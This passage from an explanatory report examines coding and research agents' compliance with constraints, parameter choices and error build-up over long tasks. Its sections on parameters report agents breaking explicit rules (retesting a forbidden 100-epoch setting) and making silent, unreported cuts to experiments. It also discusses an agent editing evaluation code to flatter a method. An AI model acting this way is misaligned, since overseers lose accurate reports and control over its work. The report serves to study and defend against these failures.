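The prediction for ANCHOR is too high, because the observed rate also requires the agent to pass the checks on relations. The gap is therefore wider than the table shows.

Failures cluster when tasks differ in difficulty, even if the failures within each task are independent. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and an agent meets each of eight constraints 95% of the time on easy tasks and 45% of the time on hard ones. Its average rate per constraint is 70%, and raising that to the eighth power predicts full compliance on about 6% of tasks. But the agent complies fully on 66% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 33% overall.

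Differences in the number of constraints have a similar effect, because tasks with few constraints contribute a large share of the perfect results. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied fully in 28.1% of the first two turns of each project and in none after the sixth. Some answers also fail every constraint at once, for example when the model refuses or runs out of space partway through. In Vasileva's study, DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of the constraints and gave a perfect answer to 22.4% of the requests, which suggests that most of its answers met either all of their constraints or none.

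When failures cluster, fewer tasks have any broken constraints, but those that do have more of them. In ANCHOR, Claude Opus 4.8 broke about 850 constraints across the 290 tasks that failed at least one check. That is an average of 2.9 per failed task, compared with 2.5 if the failures had been independent. A reviewer who finds one broken constraint in a change therefore has reason to look for others. The per-constraint rate doesn't determine how often an agent will comply fully, so a team has to measure full compliance on its own tasks.

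Errors in the benchmarks compound in the same way, making agents look worse than they are. Five engineers examined the constraints in 50 of the ANCHOR tasks and judged 94% of the constraints feasible. If the remaining 6% were scattered at random, nearly four tasks in 10 would contain at least one constraint that no agent could meet, so no agent could satisfy every constraint in more than about 61% of tasks. The scoring also understates agents' performance by counting a task as failed when an agent rightly gives up a low-priority constraint to meet a more important one.

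Errors by a judging model can instead make compliance look higher than it is. Kutomanov notes that in *When Instructions Multiply*, with 10 instructions at once, a judging model passed 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21.3%. ANCHOR's judge agreed with human engineers on 89.4% of a test sample, but several of its common mistakes were too lenient, such as accepting a report that covered only part of what the constraint required. The 19.0% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

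### Constraints that make the software harder to build

In the failures described so far, models broke a constraint. In *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), the agents mostly kept to the constraints, but their programs worked less well.

The researchers asked agents to build the server side of a blogging website, the part that stores users, articles and comments and answers requests from the browser. A 500-line specification fixed the interface: which requests the server must accept and what it must return. This interface never changed. Every version of the task also named one of eight web frameworks, which are toolkits for building such servers. The researchers then added up to three further constraints:

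- At level L0, the agent had to use the named framework and could organize the rest as it liked.
- At L1, it also had to meet one further constraint, which was either a particular architecture or a particular database. The architecture divided the code into four layers and limited which layer could depend on which.
- At L2, it had to meet two further constraints. One of them could now be an object-relational mapper, a library that lets a program work with database records as if they were ordinary objects in its code.
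- At L3, it had to combine the architecture, the database and the mapper.

The same tests covered all 80 versions. They sent 32 requests to the finished server and made 291 assertions (individual checks on the replies, such as whether a new article appears in the list). The tests checked only the server's behavior, so an agent could organize its code in any way and still pass. Separate programs checked whether the code used the required architecture, database and mapper.

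Eight combinations of model and scaffold passed more than half the assertions at L0. Their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points from L0 to L3, with drops of about 14 to 45 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 86.4% to 46.1% in one scaffold. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest pass rate at L3, 78.6%, but only 8.3% of its attempts passed every assertion and met every constraint.

Forgetting constraints as the list grew seems to explain little of the agents' decline. An attempt that broke a structural constraint got zero for all its assertions, but when Dente and colleagues removed that penalty, the average loss shrank only from 30 points to 28. In their analysis of 194 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% failed because of a broken constraint. In 71%, the server started and accepted requests but gave wrong answers. The most common causes were faulty database queries, errors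 in handling logins, and crashes from misuse of the database or the mapper.

The constraints therefore acted mainly by making the program harder to write. In pairs of tasks that differed in a single constraint, requiring PostgreSQL lowered the pass rate by 19 percentage points, the simpler SQLite by 14, and the architecture by nine. Requiring a mapper on top of a database made almost no difference. These effects should have been more alike if the number of constraints was what mattered. The choice of framework, which was fixed even at L0, mattered as much as all the rest. For the three models with full data, the average pass rate was 49% with Flask, a minimal framework, and 24% with FastAPI, which relies more on built-in conventions.

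This helps explain an apparent conflict with ANCHOR, where adding constraints raised the share of tasks agents solved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations. Most of ANCHOR's constraints govern how the agent works, and an agent can ignore an instruction to reproduce a bug first and still fix the bug. By contrast, an agent that has to store its data in PostgreSQL must get PostgreSQL to work.

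The size of the effect is uncertain. The study used one interface, and cost restricted three of the models to 16 of the 80 tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of the assertions at L2 and 48% at L3, which doesn't fit a steady decline. In another test, agents had to restore missing features in existing projects that had a database, a mapper and a layered design. GPT-5.2 fully succeeded in 55% of those attempts at best, and the other models did worse. So the difficulty also appears in existing projects, though this test had no version without constraints for comparison.

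### Whether prohibitions fade faster

Many of a team's most important constraints are prohibitions, such as "don't touch the evaluation code" or "don't delete old results." Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that agents lose track of prohibitions sooner than of positive instructions.

In the experiment, a model investigated a fault in a simulated web service. On the second turn, it read a file with eight formatting rules for its replies. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

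With Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while the model included the required incident number every time. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant tool descriptions to the prompt, compliance with the ban was only 50% at turn 5. Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of other text that competes with the rules for the model's attention. Required items are also easier to maintain because each correct reply leaves an example in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves no such example.

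The evidence for a general difference between prohibitions and instructions is thin, though. Nearly all the decline in compliance came from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also began to break a ban on code blocks, but it followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 followed one of the positive instructions, to end each reply with a fixed tag, in fewer than half its reports. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule, and one of those, Gemma 4, showed no decline.

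In other studies, by contrast, prohibitions held up well. The most durable constraint in Vasileva's tests was a ban on a particular word. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which compliance with prohibitions hardly fell when models had to solve a second problem while following format rules. In ANCHOR, the limits on scope and security, many of them prohibitions, were among the constraints that agents respected most. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents' failures are concentrated in rules that demand action.

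Whether a rule opposes a model's usual behavior may affect compliance more than the rule's form does. Huang and colleagues gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, drawn from sources such as instruction files, tool descriptions and user requests. They also ran tasks with a rule left out to see what each model did by default. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behavior. Claude Opus 4.7, the best, followed 85.9% of all the rules but 78.6% of those that opposed its defaults. Models tend to use bullet points in long reports, so obeying a ban on them means constantly overriding that tendency, while a ban on an ordinary word may rarely affect what they write.

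Under this reading, a model would find it easy to obey the ban on changing the evaluation code until the new training method scored badly and editing that code would make the method look better. None of these experiments tested this situation. Gamage's rules were all about format, so it is unclear whether compliance with bans on harmful actions falls at the same rate.

### Newer models and shorter lists

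Compliance has improved quickly from one model to the next. In Vasileva's benchmark, GPT-5.2 met 34.0% of the constraints and GPT-5.5 met 79.8%. GPT-5.2's rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at two constraints, and GPT-5.5's did so at seven. In MTAC-IFBench, GLM-5.1 complied fully in 8.9% of the turns and GLM-5.2 in 12.7%. Current models probably do better than these figures, because the newest model in any of these studies, Claude Opus 4.8, already has a successor.

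Under the product rule, once a model is already reliable, small improvements on each constraint produce large gains in full compliance. With 13 constraints, going from 95% to 99% on each would raise the all-constraint rate from 51% to 88%. With eight constraints, about the average in ANCHOR, a model would need 98.7% compliance on each to satisfy all of them in 90% of tasks.

Better wording helps some models more than others. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on the same design for a small task-management program, written in five formats ranging from ordinary prose to typed code interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average quality differed by only 0.17 points on a 10-point scale between the best and worst formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, built 33% of the required functions from the prose version and all of them from the code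 interfaces. Each model had only three runs per format, but the result suggests that a team using a strong model has little to gain from rewriting its rules in a more formal style.

Repeating the rules may help more. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns of conversation about images. Restating all of them at the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may benefit less from the reminder.

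The surest way to improve the odds is to enforce constraints without relying on the agent. If the team makes the evaluation code read-only, the agent can't break that constraint with an ordinary edit, and its factor in the product becomes practically 100%. A formatting program can do the same for rules about indentation and line length. The team can't enforce equal training this way until it decides which settings the two methods must share and what values they should have.

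## How models choose and change parameters

Suppose the team now decides that equal training means training both methods with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1 for 90 epochs. These are parameters, or values that set how code or an experiment behaves. The batch size is the number of examples the program processes before each update to the model's internal numbers. The learning rate sets how far each update moves those numbers, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

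An agent can get a parameter wrong in four situations:

- The request gives a value, such as the 90 epochs, and the agent must keep it.
- The request leaves a value out, such as how to treat damaged training examples, and the agent must choose one.
- A value appears in several places that must agree, for example in both the training script and a settings file.
- A value prevents a run from finishing, and the agent changes it to get past the obstacle.

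### Values to keep and values that must agree

Agents sometimes use a value that their instructions rule out. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments for Amazon's book recommendations. In one of the two systems, the agent had instructions not to test training for 100 epochs again because it made the model overfit. The agent tested it at least six times across several runs, reasoning that the circumstances had changed. The researchers partly blame the lack of a lasting record of failed experiments, but that can't be the whole explanation, because this rule was in the agent's instructions.

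In one run from the same project, two parameter values were incompatible. The evaluation program's 600-second limit was too short for a batch 10 times the usual size, and eleven experiments in a row failed before a person stepped in.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes an agent that was tuning a classifier by editing a file called train.py. In the fast mode that these runs used, the program took the batch size and the number of epochs from its environment (settings passed to a program when it starts) and ignored the values in the file. The agent kept changing the batch size in train.py, which had no effect and, unlike a timeout, produced no error. A reader of the log could easily conclude that batch size didn't matter, although no run had tried a different one. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but a stronger model would face the same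 problem if it could see only the file.

### Why a wrong value often raises no error

A program can reject a parameter name that doesn't exist, but it usually contains no record of the value the team wanted. A function that takes a learning rate accepts either 0.1 or 0.025, because both are valid numbers.

Language models make many mistakes that software can catch. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) examined model-written files for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from a configuration file. Errors in arguments (the named values in the file) made up 63.1% of the technical errors, and the models often invented elements that seem never to have existed in Terraform. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) found that models also often invent addresses and arguments when writing calls to web services.

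Models can also get parameters wrong when a software library changes. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on functions that had changed in newer versions of a library. Some programs called the right function but still failed when they ran. Wrong parameters were the most common update-related failure, at 26.6%. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and current models may do better. An agent that runs its code will also see most of these errors and can fix them.

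Other mistakes let the program run. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a Python command that fetches a web page and passes its search terms through the argument "data" instead of "params", which normally works. Python accepts this, but sends the terms in a part of the request that many servers ignore, so the user may get the wrong page.

Security code has the same weakness. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced valid Java programs in 94.4% of 1,080 attempts, but 36.6% of those programs misused a security interface, whether through wrong arguments or other mistakes.

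Misread data values can also distort an analysis without causing an error. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked agents to reproduce a published study of immigration and support for social policy. In one survey, an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered. An analysis that treats this code as a real income still runs normally, but it gives those people enormous incomes.

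### When memory runs out

In the training comparison, suppose the old method trains as planned, but the new one needs more memory and its run crashes. The agent cuts the new method's batch size to 64 and its epochs to 10 but doesn't change the learning rate. The run then finishes, the new method scores two points lower, and the agent reports that the old method is better.

With 51,200 training examples, the two runs would compare like this:

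| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epochs | 90 | 10 |
| Updates to the model | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Examples processed | 4,608,000 | 512,000 |

The new method made fewer than half as many updates and processed one-ninth as many examples. The team wanted to know the difference between the methods at the planned settings:

score(new, 256, 0.1, 90) − score(old, 256, 0.1, 90)

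The agent measured something else:

score(new, 64, 0.1, 10) − score(old, 256, 0.1, 90)

The second difference equals the first plus the effect of the cuts on the new method, which nobody measured. If the cuts lowered the new method's score by five points, the method would have won by three at the planned settings. If they lowered it by one point, the method would have lost by one. Both are consistent with the result, so the comparison doesn't identify the method's effect. A win for the new method would be ambiguous too, because shorter training can raise a score by keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely.

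The agent also left the learning rate at 0.1, which adds to the problem. A common heuristic, linear scaling, changes the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. With batches of 64 instead of 256, the program makes four updates where it used to make one, so each update should move the model about a quarter as far. The learning rate would then be 0.1 × 64/256 = 0.025. The agent's value is four times as high and could make training unstable. Linear scaling is only a starting point and doesn't suit every training algorithm. Following it here would still leave the new method with 10 epochs against 90.

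Cutting the epochs saved time but not memory, because the program needs about as much memory for 10 epochs as for 90. The agent could probably have kept the batch size at 256 as well by using gradient accumulation, in which the program processes four groups of 64 examples and combines the results into a single update. If that doesn't work, the agent can retrain the old method at the reduced settings and report the change. The team then gets a fair comparison, though only for small-scale training.

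Sometimes a bug causes the memory error. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with agents, describes an agent that concluded a method "doesn't scale" after its code ran out of memory building a large, unnecessary matrix. Once the agent had replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. The guide also tells agents to change exactly one thing per experiment, because they are often tempted to add a new idea to a change that has just worked. The cuts in the training comparison break this rule because the runs differ in method, batch size and epochs.

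Some research systems reduce the batch size automatically. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports a 27-day campaign in which a language model diagnosed failed experiments, patched the code and requeued the experiments. Of 64 such repairs, 52 worked the first time. Cutting the batch size after a memory error was a common repair. It keeps the experiments going, but the repaired run is no longer directly comparable with runs that kept the original batch size.

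### Silent changes in 30 reproduction runs

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for this kind of shortcut in attempts to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. For each one, a written contract listed the datasets, the methods to compare, the required components and the expected scores. Three layers of checks then examined the work:

- A quantitative check covers the reported scores. The paper describes it as a comparison with the published values, although the procedure in the appendix only confirms that the required scores are present.
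- A language model reads the agent's report and judges whether the experiment supports the original paper's claims.
- A program searches the code for the components that the method requires.

The researchers found at least one shortcut in 17 of the 30 runs (56.7%). This figure mostly reflects unfinished work, because 16 of those 17 runs left out datasets, comparisons or other required results. In five runs the agent dropped or replaced a core part of the experiment, which is a different problem from changing a setting.

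Six runs (20%) contained undisclosed changes to the experimental procedure. Yu and colleagues describe these as cuts to settings such as batch size and epochs, but their case descriptions mention fewer epochs in only one of the six. In that run, the agent was supposed to start from an already trained version of PEGASUS, a model that summarizes text. When the download failed, the agent trained the model from scratch for three epochs on 50,000 examples, and PEGASUS scored below two models it should have beaten. The other five cases included a skipped part of the training procedure and nonstandard evaluation settings. The 20% therefore measures undisclosed changes in general, and the evidence for silently reduced parameters is weaker.

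The paper's sample contract, written for a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory, explicitly allowed smaller batches and fewer epochs. Such reductions become misleading when the agent doesn't report them or draws conclusions about the full-scale method from a small run.

The quantitative check contributed the least. The full system averaged 44.2 on the researchers' own 100-point scale. Its score fell by 5.5 points when they switched off the language model's review, but by only 0.7 when they switched off the quantitative check. A likely reason is that a run with the wrong settings can still produce plausible scores.

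### Choosing values that the request leaves open

When nobody has set a parameter, two runs of the same agent may choose different values. Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how much this matters in data analysis in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave models 12 years of records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code that combined the files, identified reappointments, calculated the reappointment rate for each organization and year, and tested whether that rate was related to the number of appointments.

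The researchers used six models, two ways of prompting and four temperature settings (temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words). They ran each of the 48 configurations 10 times. GPT-5-mini doesn't allow a custom temperature, so only two of its eight configurations were distinct.

Identical configurations could produce different estimates, even at temperature zero. Across the study, the estimated relationship varied in size and sign. In most runs it was still not statistically significant, but a few runs that used a single prompt for the whole task could have led an analyst to the opposite conclusion.

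Most of the variation came from how the models prepared the data. The request didn't specify how to sort the records, what to do with missing names or exactly which records to include. The sort order, for example, can determine which of two records counts as the original appointment and which the reappointment. The models wrote their code in one go, without seeing intermediate results, so an agent that can inspect the data might make fewer mistakes.

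But agents that inspect the data also disagree. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, test six hypotheses on 10 years of trading in a large stock-market fund. One question was whether trading volume had changed, and it didn't specify whether to measure volume in dollars or shares. Agents that used dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers. Both answers can be right, because the dollar value of trading can grow while fewer shares change hands if each share costs more.

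On three of the other hypotheses, no single choice explained more than 21% of the variation. Choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics, while every Opus agent used another. A team that picks a model therefore also picks some default settings.

After reading reviews by other agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of the estimates stayed almost the same. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread sharply within some groups. On trading volume, however, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao reasonably interpret this as imitation, since good reasons would have moved most agents in the same direction.

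The wording of the request can shift the results too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets from four models released in 2025. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the encouraging prompts, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect. An automated audit rejected a third of the analyses, and excluding these narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them.

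### How human analysts compare

People given the same data also reach different conclusions. In a study by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered 100 published studies, each reanalysed independently by at least five researchers. Within a narrow tolerance, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Of the rest, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

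Data preparation is a major source of disagreement among people as well. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy three times. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points when the teams had few restrictions. The span rose to 4.0 points when all the teams had to use the same research design, largely because some of them didn't follow it properly. It fell to 2.4 points when they also received pre-cleaned data.

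Two studies compare agents with people on similar tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had analyzed. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. Codex was about as varied in its methods, and Claude Code tried roughly three times as many versions of the analysis per run. In Gao and Xiao's study, by contrast, the agents considered a narrower range of methods than people had. All 150 measured change by fitting a trend line, and none used the approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

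Variation between analyses is therefore no reason to prefer people to agents. The greater risk is that a team asks one agent once and never sees the other answers it could have got.

### Locking, logging and repeating

A team can lock parameters the same way it locks evaluation code. Wong built a control program that let agents propose only one change per trial and edit only the files on a list. It applied the same rules in 1,445 trials across six machine-learning tasks. In a single test, Wong deliberately submitted an edit to a protected file, and the program rejected it before training began.

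A lock like this protects files, but in Wong's main task the settings were in the one file the agent could edit. To lock the settings in the training comparison, the team would have to move the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs to a protected file and make the training script read them only from there. This would also prevent two files from giving different values. If memory ran out, the agent would have to find a solution that kept the settings, or stop and ask.

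Yu and colleagues used a softer version of this idea. After a memory error, their contract allowed the agent to process smaller groups of examples or use gradient accumulation, but not to shrink the training images. The six silent changes happened despite these contracts.

Logs that include failures make the remaining changes visible. Wong compared the control program with a loop that recorded only successful trials, and the loop omitted 43 of 50 trials. That share is higher than usual because all 30 trials on one of the two tasks failed. On the other task, the loop omitted 13 of 20.

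The log should also record the values the program actually used. If the log copied them from train.py, the batch-size edits that had no effect would look like real experiments. Once both runs have this log, a short script can list every difference between the runs. In the training comparison, the script would show 256 against 64 and 90 against 10 before anyone looked at the scores.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. In one of Wong's campaigns, 20 trials raised a classifier's score from 0.7747 to 0.7827. But five runs of the unchanged program with different random seeds averaged 0.785, with a 95% interval from 0.775 to 0.798. The apparently improved score was well within that range.

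For data analysis, Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs with models from at least two providers. Using different providers matters because runs of the same model tend to make the same choices. Fifty Opus agents agreed on how to measure market efficiency, but most of the Sonnet agents chose a different measure. Repetition also can't fix an unfair comparison. Ten more runs with batch sizes of 256 and 64 would make the team's estimate more precise, but it would still include the effect of batch size.

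A team can list the possible choices and test them all, instead of waiting for different agents to make different ones. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the reasonable options, a second rejects the invalid ones, and a script runs the combinations. They applied it to 10 published studies and produced 1,755 analyses, at a median cost of $56 per study. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The system can't test an option that no agent lists, and it relies on a language model to judge which options are valid.

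When a team already knows which values it wants, the most effective remedy is to write them in code. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 published figures with different amounts of information. When the agents had the original code, they reproduced all the estimates. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the figures exactly, and Codex matched 39.4% even with a description of the statistical model and the published results. The original code settled four data-preparation choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentioned, such as how to treat the income code 999,996.

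## How errors build up over long tasks

Even with every setting fixed in a protected file, the agent running the training comparison has to write the new method, connect it to the existing code, test it, launch the runs, read the scores and report them. An unnoticed mistake in one step carries over into the next. Each step is another chance to go wrong, so a team needs to know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

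### The time horizon

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon may need far less than five hours to do the work.

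The original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) then enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

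The horizons are less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and it estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

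The time horizon also covers only work that a program can score. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### A constant chance of failure

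A 50% success rate is too low for most tasks that other work depends on. A team needs a formula that relates task length to success rate to estimate how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 80% or 99% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. For each minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same small chance of failing. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

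success(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. It would hold if a task were a long chain of steps, each of which could end the attempt. The chances of success for successive stretches of work are multiplied together, as they are for simultaneous constraints. With a 27-hour horizon, the agent would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of failing in each minute of human work.

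Solving for t gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent that completes half of all tasks that take a person 27 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take about 8.7 hours, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322 and 27 × 0.322 is about 8.7. For a 99% success rate, the factor is 0.0145, so the tasks could take a person only about 23 minutes.

### Where the formula fits badly

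METR also publishes 80% horizons, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, were much shorter than the formula predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column uses a corrected formula explained below.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon with constant hazard | 80% horizon with falling hazard |
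|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min | 44 min |

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is the same as the old formula. When k is below 1, the hazard is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6.

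This lowers the estimates for short tasks and raises them for long ones. With k = 0.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to 4.1 hours at 80% and 84 seconds at 99%. But on a 108-hour task, four times the horizon, the agent would succeed 20% of the time instead of 6%. For the people METR timed, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon would do worse than the agent on very short tasks and better on very long ones.

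The 84-second figure depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long, which would make the figure 28 minutes. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents don't get more careful as they work. METR's data can't rule this out, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't show when an attempt went wrong. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and five hours on the other half. Its overall horizon is about 16 hours. An agent with that horizon and a constant hazard would complete 18% of 40-hour tasks, but this agent completes 38%, nearly all of them from the easy half.

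Tasks in real research work do seem to differ this much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents inside the company completed on their own 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

The same data provide an independent test of the formula. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so they would have completed about 21% of tasks of four to eight hours. They completed 35%, much closer to the 31% that the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts. In March, agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, again more than the 5% that a constant hazard predicts.

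Both formulas also assume that the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises with human time between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fall in this range, so a small change in success rate can move them a long way.

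### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the constant-hazard formula, every failure is final, but in practice an agent can read an error message and fix its code. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, its failure rate halves and its horizon doubles. If it repairs nine in 10, its horizon is 10 times as long. Two models that make mistakes equally often can therefore have very different horizons.

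Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. They examined failed runs by two older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and o1 from 2024. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two of 32. However, o1 gave up or submitted its work too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4.

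Fixing a bug depends on having a visible symptom that leads back to the cause. Playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports that the news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each. All four fixed the simplest bug every time, because its symptom appeared in the same part of the code as its cause. None, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, fixed the hardest case, in which two separate bugs hid each other.

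In the training comparison, the agent will probably notice if the new method crashes. But if the new method accidentally trains on some of the test data, the only symptom is a good score, and every later decision, such as which variant to try next, rests on that score. Agents also rarely corrected themselves unprompted in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

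A language model reads its own earlier output at every step, so one mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it measures only whether a model can keep carrying out a simple procedure.

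Models that were nearly perfect on the first turn became less accurate over later turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the conversation history with made-up histories that contained different shares of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to contain another.

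Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so the length of the text does some harm by itself. Larger models could carry out more steps, but size alone didn't remove self-conditioning. Qwen3 models showed the effect when they answered directly but not when they reasoned before each answer. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

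This form of the problem may now be small, since current agents normally reason before they act. But adding numbers is far simpler than writing software. An agent that has built three modules on a bad design has to keep working with that design even if it doesn't copy its own errors, and the extra work becomes apparent as the code base deteriorates over many changes.

A scaffold could remove failed attempts from the prompt so that the model doesn't imitate them. But the agent might then repeat them, like the agent at Amazon that kept retesting 100 epochs. A short note that a method failed, and why, would keep the useful information without the faulty output.

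Early instructions can be lost in a similar way when the scaffold compacts the history. For example, the compacted history of the training comparison might keep "compare the two methods" but drop the condition to train them equally. The agent may then train the new method for fewer epochs without breaking any instruction it can still see. A constant hazard doesn't account for this, because the chance of such a loss is close to zero early in a task and jumps at each compaction.

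### Average success and consistency

The time horizon is an average over many tasks, and agents with the same average can behave differently. For example, two agents may each succeed 80% of the time, but one always completes the same 80% of tasks while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task. If a team runs every task five times, the first agent passes all five attempts on 80% of tasks, and the second on only about 33%.

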